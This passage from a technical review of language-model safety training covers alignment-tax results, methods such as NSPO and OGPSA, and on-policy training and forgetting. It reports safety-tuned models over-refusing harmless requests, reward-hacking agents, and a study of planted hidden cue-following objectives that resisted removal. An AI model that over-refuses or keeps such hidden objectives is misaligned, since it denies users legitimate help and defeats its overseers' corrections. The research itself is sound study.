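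Suppression also seems to take very little training. In another experiment by Xie and colleagues, training s1.1-7B on ten examples from STAR-1 raised its share of safe answers from 38.3% to 98.2%, about the same as training on 1,000 examples did. If so few are enough, most of a typical safety dataset adds to the drift without adding much safety. But the model trained on ten examples answered only 30% of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, whereas the original model answered all of them.

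Some loss remains after these improvements. Even with rewritten data, full fine-tuning on DirectRefusal lowered s1.1-7B's score by about 9 points and s1.1-32B's by about 8. Suppression could have caused these drops, or they could have come from repeating a narrow set of examples five times. These studies can't distinguish the two because none includes a control fine-tuned on 1,000 *harmless* questions with equally short, unfamiliar answers. If that control lost as much as the models trained on DirectRefusal, suppression would not be the cause.

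The numbers also come almost entirely from open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025, so they are better evidence of what causes the tax than of its size in the leading models of late 2026.

### What a lost answer leaves undecided

When a benchmark answer goes from right to wrong, the model has become less likely to give the correct answer. This is suppression as defined at the start, and the knowledge may or may not have been removed. Harmon and colleagues say their own measure can reflect a failure to bring out knowledge that the model still has.

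They also have direct evidence of this from two tests of the versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for programming. The models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when given a plain chat prompt, but much less when the prompt included a few worked examples showing the expected format. The parameters were the same in both tests, so lost knowledge cannot explain the difference. When asked who was president of the United States, one of these models might reply and then continue with code, sometimes with the answer inside the code, where the scoring program could not find it. Some models trained for reasoning about code gave numbers when the test required a letter.

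Safety training can also make an ability seem lost when it isn't. Xie and colleagues found that models trained on DirectRefusal kept repeating stock phrases such as "I should not answer this question", which they say explains why the models' answers to mathematics problems shared so little wording with the original model's. If the models were refusing to do mathematics, part of the 39-point loss on DirectRefusal was due to over-refusal, and they may still have been able to solve the problems.

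The losses Kim and colleagues measured also suggest that training changed the model's behaviour more than it erased facts. After DPO on all the helpfulness pairs, Llama lost 9.9 points on an instruction-following test and 8.6 on arithmetic word problems, but only 2.6 on MMLU.

Benchmarks can also miss damage, as multiple-choice tests did in Krishnan and colleagues' unlearning experiments. Higher scores don't necessarily reflect new knowledge either. Harmon and colleagues think much of the improvement after instruction tuning comes from models making better use of knowledge they already had, since a base model often needs a carefully written prompt to show its knowledge.

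## What can be added to the objective to protect the rest of the model?

Earlier sections described two additions that protect a model's other knowledge: an SFT term on the preferred answers and, in unlearning, a retain loss. Developers can also limit how much the model's outputs change, make safety a separate goal, average the weights from before and after training, or alter each gradient before applying it.

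### The KL penalty

The KL penalty keeps the new model's answers close to the reference model's, including the answers that training should suppress. In the example of the novelist's address, raising β from 1 to 3 brings the harmless answers closer to their original probabilities but makes the address seven times as likely.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found this trade-off when they raised the penalty for InstructGPT to recover benchmark scores lost during RLHF. Reward on held-out prompts fell significantly, and scores on DROP and SQuAD, two reading comprehension tests, never fully recovered. Measuring the penalty against the original GPT-3 instead of the SFT model gave similar results.

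In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried KL penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. A larger penalty prevented some forgetting, but the model also gained less reward. Below 0.05, training collapsed before the model reached its highest possible reward, and the model typically started suddenly refusing to answer or stopping mid-sentence. Some KL penalty is therefore useful for keeping training stable, even if it is a blunt way to preserve knowledge.

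### Mixing in pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues had more success when they added some of the original pretraining objective to the reinforcement learning:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi_\theta(x)\right]$$

The first expectation is the usual RLHF objective. The second rewards the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text, and γ sets its weight. This text is unrelated to the training prompts, so the second term can protect subjects the KL penalty never covers.

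The added term reduced the drop in score on every benchmark where InstructGPT had declined, and the model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Raters liked its answers about as much as before. However, the model still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The experiment also provides little evidence about suppression, because OpenAI prioritized helpfulness during training even when a user asked for something harmful.

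Few developers outside the company that trained a model have its pretraining data. Lin and colleagues chose OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its data are public. They mixed in up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment text, which was well under 1% of the original 1.2 trillion tokens. This protected reading comprehension better than averaging the model's weights did, but protected common sense and translation less well. Lin and colleagues suggest that such a small sample leaves some abilities underrepresented.

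### Safety as a constraint

If annotators must choose the better of two responses, their choice mixes judgements about helpfulness and harm, and the single label can hide a conflict between the two. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, while a refusal is less harmful.

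Dai and colleagues therefore asked annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each answer as safe or unsafe. They used these data to train a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. The safety labels fix the zero point of C, so harmful answers should have positive costs and harmless ones negative costs.

Ideally, the language model would maximise R while every answer had a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead. They solve

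$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]+\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d)\big]$$

where d sets how strict the limit is. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating λ, the price of harm. When the average cost is above the limit of −d, λ rises and harm counts for more. When it is below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. With a fixed price, the model could keep earning credit for becoming more cautious long after it was safe enough.

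A limit on the average cost can still allow very harmful answers. With d = 0, nine answers with a cost of −1 offset one with a cost of 9. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that tighten the constraint. HC-RLHF requires the model to meet it with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

Human evaluators judged Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, both more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training. But R, like the reward in ordinary RLHF, covers only answers to the training prompts. The separate goals also do not replace the KL penalty, which Safe RLHF still uses, as *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) notes.

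### Setting the price of harm in advance

Adjusting λ during training requires repeated rounds of reinforcement learning. MoCAN, a method from *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024), finds the right λ before training begins. For any fixed λ, the combined reward is r + λh, where h measures how far an answer's safety is above the required level. The formula for the ideal solution applies to that reward too, so a developer can work out what each λ would do by using only answers sampled from the reference model:

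$$\lambda^*=\arg\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda h(x,y)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The inner expectation is the normalising sum Z(x) from the ideal solution.

Suppose the reference model answers a question about the novelist with her books 80% of the time and her address 20%. Users find the address more helpful, so it has a reward of 1 and the books 0. The developer wants the address to appear at most 5% of the time, and β is 1. With λ = 0, the ideal model would give the address 40% of the time. Subtracting λ from the address's reward makes the odds of the address against the books 0.25 × exp(1 − λ), which equals the required 1 to 19 when λ ≈ 2.56. MoCAN then labels pairs of answers with the combined reward and trains on them with DPO. A variant, PeCAN, replaces the reward and safety models with two preference-trained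 language models.

The calculation is exact only for the ideal solution. A real model trained with DPO can fail to reach that solution for the reasons given earlier, and λ doesn't adapt if that happens.

### Safety inside the preference target

BFPO, from *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (2024), combines both goals in one supervised loss. Its pairs contain a more helpful answer, y_h, and a less helpful one, y_l. As before, Δ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The loss is

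$$L_{\mathrm{BFPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\Delta_h-\Delta_l-\frac{\tfrac32 I(y_h)-\tfrac12 I(y_l)-\alpha}{\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

where I marks whether an answer is safe. If I is 1 for safe answers and 0 for unsafe ones, and α = 0.5, the targets are as follows:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target for τ(Δ_h − Δ_l) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
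| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

BFPO trains the model to favour the more helpful answer when that answer is safe, and to disfavour it otherwise. As in IPO, the target is finite, but the loss doesn't rule out likelihood displacement. BFPO also draws equal-sized batches from a safety dataset and a helpfulness dataset, which trains the model on ordinary tasks during safety training, much as mixing in pretraining text does.

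### Averaging old and new weights

Another approach leaves the training unchanged and edits the result. If θ₀ stands for the weights before RLHF and θ for the weights after it, model averaging uses

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

with α between 0 and 1. A developer can try many values of α without training the model again.

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with several other protections. Their main training method sampled 32 answers to each prompt, picked the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on it. As reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse, while common sense improved at first and then declined. Stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, penalising changes to the outputs and training only a small set of added weights all reduced these losses but also reduced reward. Averaging offered a better trade-off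 than nearly all of them.

It isn't obvious why averaging the old and new weights should work, because it shrinks every change by the same fraction, whether useful or harmful. For small changes, the gain in reward and the loss of ability should therefore shrink together. Averaging does better than that only if most of the gain in reward comes early on the path from the old weights to the new ones and most of the damage comes late, or if a mixture of the two models is better than either.

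Lin and colleagues favour the second explanation. The old and new models may rely on different features of the text, and a model that uses both sets is less likely to fail. They expect the benefit to be greatest in the early layers, where different tasks share basic features such as word meanings. In line with this, averaging only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers improved both reward and general ability.

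Lin and colleagues then used different values of α for the early, middle and late layers, chosen to keep reward high. For Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. They say the method reduces the alignment tax but doesn't eliminate it. Averaging is also less dependable than these results suggest, since it worsened two of the three models Harmon and colleagues tried.

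Such win rates and rewards mostly measure how helpful answers are. Moving a model's weights partway back to their old values may preserve its pleasant style but cause it to answer harmful requests again. A later experiment on safety training, described below, found roughly this.

### Null-space projection

A more selective method would block only the changes that affect other abilities. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) try to do this by changing the gradients. Their method, NSPO, applies to a network's linear layers, which multiply a list of input numbers k by a weight matrix W to produce the output Wk.

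Let K be a matrix whose columns are the inputs that a layer receives while the model processes general text. If safety training changes W by Δ, the layer's outputs on that text become

$$(W+\Delta)K=WK+\Delta K$$

If ΔK = 0, the outputs stay exactly the same. Changes with this property lie in the *null space* of K. They can be large because they act only in directions that the general inputs don't use.

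NSPO finds these directions and restricts training to them:

1. Run the original model on 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and programming tasks, and record each layer's inputs as the columns of K.
2. Compute KKᵀ, which is much smaller than K because its size depends on the number of values in each input, not on the number of tokens. Decompose it into perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors. Each has an eigenvalue, which is the sum of the squared components of the general inputs in that direction.
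3. Keep the directions with eigenvalues of at most 0.0005 and put them in a matrix Û. The product P = ÛÛᵀ projects any vector onto these directions.
4. During safety training, compute the usual gradient G for each layer and replace it with GP before updating the weights.

KKᵀ can stand in for K because they have the same null space. If KKᵀv = 0 for some direction v, then vᵀKKᵀv, which is the squared length of Kᵀv, is also 0, so none of the recorded inputs has a component along v.

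For example, suppose a layer has two input values and one output, and its general inputs all lie along (1, 0), such as (2, 0). The only unused direction is (0, 1), so P sets the first value of an update to zero and keeps the second, which turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). The original update would change the layer's output on (2, 0) by 3 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 6, while the projected update changes it by 0 × 2 + 4 × 0 = 0.

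How much safety training can still achieve after projection depends on the harmful inputs. In a linear layer, each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of the inputs from the training text, so the update (3, 4) could come from a harmful prompt whose input is also (3, 4). The full update changes the output on that prompt by 25, and the projected update, (0, 4), changes it by 16. But if the harmful input lies along (1, 0), so does the update, and projection removes it entirely, so this layer can't learn to treat the harmful prompt differently from general text.

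A request for a poison recipe and a chemistry exam question probably share many of these directions. If the recorded text includes chemistry, NSPO can only use what distinguishes the two, such as signs of the user's intent. The method is suited to suppression rather than removal because it is designed to preserve the processing that the harmful request shares with ordinary questions.

Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough projected step never makes the safety objective worse. Their proof shows that the inner product of the original and projected gradients is ‖GÛ‖², which can't be negative. It can be zero, as it is when the harmful input lies along (1, 0), so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the step improves the safety objective.

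### NSPO against the other methods

Niu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with NSPO and several other methods. NSPO used GRPO, with rewards from a separate model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. The table shows the percentage of unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench that each model carried out, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Llama: harmful | Llama: GSM8K | Qwen: harmful | Qwen: GSM8K |
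|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.15 | 75.44 | 41.88 | 81.65 |
| DPO on safety labels | 14.83 | 62.55 | 40.91 | 80.67 |
| Safe RLHF | 44.77 | 51.71 | 37.95 | 75.28 |
| MoCAN | 36.45 | 74.98 | 41.33 | 81.65 |
| BFPO | 29.73 | 78.32 | 34.31 | 83.85 |
| NSPO | 16.81 | 76.42 | 19.54 | 81.96 |

On Llama, DPO and NSPO suppressed harmful answers by similar amounts, but DPO lost 13 points on GSM8K and NSPO lost none. On Qwen, DPO barely changed either measure. MoCAN preserved both models' mathematics scores, but it left their harmful answers almost unchanged, so there was little damage to avoid. BFPO had the best mathematics scores but reduced harmful answers only moderately. Its training included general data, which may account for some of the improvement in mathematics.

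Safe RLHF did badly in Niu and colleagues' experiments, although Dai and colleagues, who started from a much weaker model, had reported gains in both helpfulness and safety. Niu and colleagues used the official code's settings, which may not suit newer models that companies have already aligned. Their results are better evidence that Safe RLHF needs careful tuning than that constraints can't work.

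Another method in the comparison, W-DOOR, combines SFT on safe answers with NPO on harmful ones. On Qwen it lowered the harmful share to 15.0%, further than NSPO did, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 57.9%. NPO did similar damage in unlearning when it was used without a retain loss.

NSPO also caused some losses. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. Scores on most of the other general benchmarks changed by less than a percentage point.

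### Projection or a KL penalty?

Besides using projection, NSPO differs from DPO by training on the model's own answers and using a different source of rewards, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of projection. Niu and colleagues isolated it better with an ablation, in which they removed parts of NSPO. GRPO without a KL penalty made the models much safer but significantly reduced their general abilities. Adding the penalty protected those abilities but severely weakened the safety gains. Replacing the penalty with projection preserved most of the safety gains and general abilities.

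The result fits how the two protections work. On a harmful prompt, the KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model's unsafe answers. Projection restricts only the directions in which the weights can move, without pulling the model back towards those answers.

The comparison would be more convincing with several values of β. Niu and colleagues seem to have tried only one, which their paper gives as 0.1 in the main text and 0.001 in the appendix. The larger value is a hundred times as strict, so an intermediate penalty might have come closer to NSPO. Lin and colleagues varied the penalty and still found that it did worse than averaging, which makes it less likely that better tuning would close the gap.

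Projection was also faster. A training step on Llama took 85 seconds with NSPO and 108 seconds with ordinary GRPO, which has to calculate the KL penalty.

### How far the guarantee reaches

If ΔK were exactly zero in every layer, the guarantee would extend to the whole network. The first layer's outputs on the recorded text wouldn't change, so the second layer would receive the same inputs, and so on up to the final probabilities. This assumes that training changes only the projected matrices.

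The guarantee covers only text whose inputs lie within the recorded directions. A language or subject missing from the 1,000 examples has protection only to the extent that it uses the same directions. Niu and colleagues tested this on Qwen by recording inputs from one kind of task at a time:

| Source of K | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.65 | 74.80 |
| Code only | 83.17 | 74.90 |
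| Mathematics only | 82.94 | 75.10 |
| Mixture | 83.09 | 75.00 |

They conclude that a mixture protects general abilities best, but these scores hardly differ. Recording code protected mathematics about as well as recording mathematics did, perhaps because the two kinds of text use mostly the same directions within each layer. If so, the recorded text may not need to cover every ability. But programming and mathematics are closely related, so the test provides little evidence about, for example, knowledge of history or a rare language.

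The threshold makes the guarantee approximate even for the recorded text. With far more tokens than directions, almost every direction gets a little use, and few eigenvalues are exactly zero. If NSPO keeps all directions with eigenvalues up to t, the change in the layer's outputs obeys

$$\|\Delta K\|_F\le\sqrt{t}\,\|\Delta\|_F$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. At t = 0.0005, the change across all the recorded tokens is at most about 2.2% of the size of the update. In the two-dimensional case, suppose the general inputs vary slightly along (0, 1), with an eigenvalue of 0.0004. The update (0, 4) then changes the outputs by 4 × √0.0004 = 0.08 instead of zero. Such leftovers are small in one layer, but later layers receive slightly altered inputs and can amplify the difference.

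The threshold seemed to matter little. When Niu and colleagues raised it a hundredfold, from 0.0005 to 0.05, Qwen's GSM8K accuracy stayed between 81.2% and 82.2%, and the share of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench stayed between 21.1% and 23.0%. They recommend a moderate threshold as the best balance between safety and ability, but differences this small could be noise.

The choice of optimiser can also weaken the guarantee. The proof assumes that training subtracts a multiple of the projected gradient from the weights. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, first rescales each number in the gradient separately. Suppose general inputs lie along (1, 1), so that a projected update points along (1, −1). If Adam halves the second number, the update becomes (1, −0.5), which changes the model's outputs on general inputs. To avoid this, a developer would have to project after the rescaling.

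### Protecting losses instead of layer inputs

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) presents a related method called orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). It is designed to keep only the model's loss unchanged on a few reference datasets, whereas NSPO is designed to keep each layer's outputs unchanged on general text.

For each reference dataset, OGPSA computes the gradient of the loss over all the model's parameters. As in *SAVeR²*, a small safety step at right angles to that gradient leaves the loss almost unchanged. The method turns the reference gradients into perpendicular directions u_j of length one, then removes those directions from the safety gradient g:

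$$\tilde g=g-\sum_j\langle g,u_j\rangle\,u_j$$

If the only reference gradient points along (1, 0), a safety gradient of (3, 4) again becomes (0, 4), but here the two numbers stand for parameters of the whole model rather than inputs to one layer. The main experiments used two reference datasets, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, so OGPSA removed at most two directions out of billions. OGPSA therefore restricts safety training much less than NSPO does, but it also protects general abilities less.

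This protection holds only for small steps, and the reference gradients change as the model does. OGPSA therefore recalculates them every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 steps in SFT. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues calculated them only once before DPO, Qwen's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 3.3% to 1.5%. With regular updates, it was 3.4%.

They also compared OGPSA with several other protections during SFT on 10,000 safety examples. StrongReject measures how well a model resists harmful requests, IFEval measures how well it follows precise instructions, and AdvGLUE measures how well it handles language tasks with deliberately altered wording. Higher scores are better on all three.

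| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8 | 3.3 | 64.3 | 77.6 |
| SFT | 90.5 | 0.8 | 57.3 | 69.5 |
| SFT, then averaging | 66.7 | 2.2 | 61.7 | 73.8 |
| SFT with LoRA | 95.5 | 0.7 | 51.4 | 69.8 |
| SFT with general data | 70.4 | 3.5 | 53.4 | 75.4 |
| SFT with GPM | 86.7 | 1.1 | 61.9 | 68.8 |
| SFT with OGPSA | 87.4 | 3.6 | 63.0 | 69.7 |

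Averaging kept 48% of the safety gain and undid 54% to 63% of the losses on the other three tests, which is close to what we would expect if it shrank all the effects of training by about half. Averaging therefore looks much less attractive for suppression than it did in Lin and colleagues' experiments on reward.

LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, made the model safer than ordinary SFT did, but instruction following got worse. A similar method caused no loss of reasoning ability in Xie and colleagues' work, so training fewer weights doesn't reliably protect a model. Adding general data restored factual answers but lost almost half the safety gain. It also took over four hours, compared with just under three for OGPSA and just under two for SFT alone.

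OGPSA kept 93% of the safety gain and recovered most of what SFT had lost on IFEval. However, it did no better than unprotected SFT on AdvGLUE, which measures an ability that neither reference dataset was designed to test. The choice of reference data also mattered in the DPO experiments. The SimpleQA score was only 1.9% with helpfulness as the sole reference. With truthfulness alone it was 3.2%, but instruction following was worse than with both references. A developer using OGPSA has to decide in advance which abilities to protect.

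In DPO training, projection raised Qwen's StrongReject score from 63.6 to 72.6, which doesn't follow from the theory. Removing part of the safety gradient can't make a small step better at lowering the safety loss, because the full gradient is already the steepest direction. The improvement must come from how the training generalizes to new harmful requests, but the experiments don't explain it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues say their guarantee is local and covers only the chosen reference losses, so it doesn't ensure that the model will keep all its abilities.

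OGPSA and NSPO have not been compared directly. The closest comparison is between OGPSA and GPM, an older method that, like NSPO, protects the directions of a layer's inputs. GPM matched OGPSA on safety and came close on IFEval, but it didn't prevent the fall in SimpleQA. The SimpleQA scores are so low that they depend on few correct answers, and a model can lose those by declining to answer as well as by forgetting. GPM also lacks NSPO's reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from its result which kind of projection preserves more.

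## Does training on the model's own outputs protect knowledge and bad behaviour alike?

The protections in the last section add something to training or restrict it. On-policy training may give some protection by itself, because a model that learns from answers it has just sampled tends to stay close to where it started. This is useful when a sound model only has to learn something new, but it could also preserve faults in the starting model.

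### Reweighting answers or importing them

Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability p, and treat the answer as a single choice with its own score. SFT has the same gradient as gradient ascent with the sign reversed, so it pushes the answer's score up with a strength of 1 − p. In reinforcement learning, the model has to sample the answer first, and the average push on its score is

$$p\,(r-\bar r)$$

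where r is the answer's reward and r̄ is the model's average reward on that prompt. With p = 0.001, a reward of 1 and an average near 0, the push is about 0.001, compared with 0.999 in SFT. Reinforcement learning mostly moves probability between answers the model already gives, while SFT can pull the model towards any text.

Researchers often describe this difference with two directions of KL divergence. If π\* is the distribution that training aims at, then

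$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi^*(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

SFT on answers drawn from π\* minimises the forward KL, since the SFT loss differs from it only by a constant. RLHF minimises the reverse KL, as the derivation of the ideal solution showed.

Suppose the target answers a question about the novelist with her novels or her prizes, equally often, and only rarely with a jumble of the two. Two models miss this target in different ways:

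| Distribution | Novels | Prizes | Jumble | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Even spread | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| One peak | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL heavily penalises the one-peak model for hardly ever listing prizes, because it averages over the target's answers. Reverse KL averages over the model's own answers, so it penalises the even spread for producing so many jumbles. By this reasoning, reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting than SFT, because the model can shift from an old peak to a new one.

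Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the opposite in real models and used a simulation to explain it. The target curve had an old peak at −3, representing existing knowledge, and a smaller new peak at 3.5, representing the new task. When the simulated model had only one peak, training had to move it from the old position to the new one, and reverse KL lost slightly more of the overlap with the old peak than forward KL (0.70 against 0.64). But a language model has many peaks. When the simulated model started with a second peak at 0.5, reverse KL moved that peak to 3.5 and left the old one nearly intact. Forward KL lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old peak, because its training samples came only from the new peak and shifted weight towards it.

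The simulation has limits. Forward KL used 15 times the learning rate of reverse KL because it failed to learn the new peak at the lower rate. Reverse KL also began to forget when the new peak was further away.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. Both methods used the same prompts, and GRPO had no KL penalty, so a penalty could not explain any closeness to the starting model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best results of each method at equal skill on the new task. As GRPO improved the new skill, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. SFT forgot a good deal in reaching similar skill, and in mathematics even small gains came with substantial forgetting. A robot-control model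 that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

The researchers needed many complete training runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they used a small image classifier. They first trained it to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct label for an image of an even digit. They then trained it on digits alone and tested what it had forgotten about clothing.

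The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π₀ ‖ π), the forward KL from the starting model π₀ to the trained model π, measured only on the new task. A quadratic function of this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for both SFT and RL, while measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the quadratic function explained 71%.

The digit task also shows why on-policy training stays close to the starting model. Suppose that model gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.16 for an image of a 4, and each odd label 0.04. If it samples labels and keeps only the correct ones, each even label ends up with a probability of 0.2. This is the closest always-correct distribution to the original, with a KL divergence from it of −log 0.8, or about 0.22. An SFT dataset that labels every even image "0" is just as accurate, but it trains the model toward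 a distribution with a KL divergence of −log 0.16, or about 1.83.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the perfect solution nearest the starting model, provided that the model's possible distributions form a suitable family. Neural networks generally don't meet that condition, so the theorem explains why training tends towards the nearest solution but doesn't guarantee that it gets there. This tendency only makes a difference when more than one answer is acceptable.

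Two further experiments support this account. In the first, SFT on labels drawn from the nearest perfect distribution caused even less forgetting than RL, so forgetting depends on the distribution the model ends up with, not on the training algorithm. In the second, a version of RL that ignored wrong answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, while SimPO, a preference loss that lowers the probability of wrong answers from a fixed dataset, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The protection therefore did not come from learning from mistakes. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain why a shift on the new task damages performance on old ones.

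### How strong is the link?

Chen and colleagues agree that on-policy data are the main cause. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where SFT used answers from a larger Llama model. "Lost" is the average percentage-point drop in accuracy on other tasks.

| New task | SFT: gained | SFT: lost | GRPO: gained | GRPO: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
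| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models on instruction following. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, SFT caused little or no forgetting, and the model scored about as well on the new task. The rewritten safety data that Xie and colleagues used were also written before training, which may be partly why the data reduced the safety tax without eliminating it.

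But Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(π₀ ‖ π) and forgetting. GRPO always had the smallest KL and the smallest losses, but KL was a poor guide to the order of the other results. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a KL of just 3.0 after training on its own old answers to knowledge questions, yet lost 14 points elsewhere. Llama-3.2-1B had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO training on arithmetic puzzles, and lost nothing. Pooling the tasks probably weakens the correlation, because KL ran into the hundreds on arithmetic but stayed below 50 on general knowledge. Even so, no single KL threshold separates safe training from harmful training.

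Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, doubt that the source of the data matters much. They trained small models to match a larger model's next-token probabilities on text that either the small or the large model had written. With a learning rate of 0.00001, scores on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 points. With a rate five times as high, they fell by 11 to 14 points, whichever model had written the text. Many comparisons of SFT and RL don't control for learning rate. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, however, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT but also left it short of its target score.

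The two results may be compatible. In the experiments by Piskorz and colleagues, the larger model sets a fixed target, so sampling from the smaller one can't lead to a nearer solution. Sampling could lead to one when training uses a reward that accepts many answers.

Models trained with reinforcement learning can also forget when the new task is unfamiliar. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on a series of recent tasks, such as navigation and analysing financial charts. With standard RL, the models forgot earlier tasks, and GRPO's KL penalty slowed learning without preventing this. They argue that keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour on the new prompts protects an old skill only if the old and new prompts are similar.

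### When every sample shows the fault

Chen and colleagues included two safety tests in their measure of forgetting, so part of what GRPO preserved was the habit of refusing harmful requests. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on mathematics became less safe as they moved further from their starting point. Training that keeps a model close to its starting point could also preserve habits that developers dislike.

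*Too Correct to Learn* (2026) gives the formula that GRPO uses to score each answer in a group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\epsilon}$$

A_i sets the direction and strength of the update for answer i, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all G answers earn the same reward, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, which is called zero-variance collapse. *Why2Speak* (2026) points out that this collapse affects prompts on which the model is confidently wrong, where learning would be most valuable.

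The table shows how often a group of eight answers contains both good and bad ones.

| Chance that one answer is good | Groups with a learning signal |
|---|---|
| 30% | 94% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

A good answer has a large effect, but only if the model produces it. If one answer in eight earns +1 and the rest earn −1, the good answer's A_i is about 2.6.

Groups without a signal are common even in ordinary training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) found them in 59% of the steps of a mathematics run. They are often harmless, and where the model already answers correctly every time, the lack of an update helps to preserve what it knows. They can do harm when the training is meant to remove a fault and the objective includes a KL penalty, because the penalty is then the only pull left on such a prompt, and it draws the model back towards the reference model, which has the fault.

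Larger models don't necessarily try the safe alternative. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), agents with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters moved through simple grid worlds designed to test safety. GRPO reinforced the first rewarding route they found, and in one of these worlds no model ever tried the safe path.

### Five ways to remove a planted objective

An unfinished research project from 2026 tested how training on a model's own outputs affects a hidden objective. The researchers taught models of 3, 4 and 20 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions by following a planted cue, which was a piece of grading code, a metadata tag or the opinion of a supposed authority. After this training, the models followed the cue at least 98% of the time. The researchers then tried five methods of removing the habit, using similar questions with the right answers. The table gives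 the fall in cue-following, in percentage points.

| Cleanup method | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83 | 63 to 95 |
| Self-distillation | 16 | 0 to 70 |
| GRPO and PPO | 13 | 0 to 98 |
| DPO | 9 | 0 to 69 |

Few GRPO or PPO runs came close to the average for those methods. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO removed most of the two technical habits with some random seeds and nothing with others. It never worked on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which in one test gave its habitual answer in all 240 samples, even at twice the normal sampling temperature. The logs of the failed runs showed no learning signal at any step.

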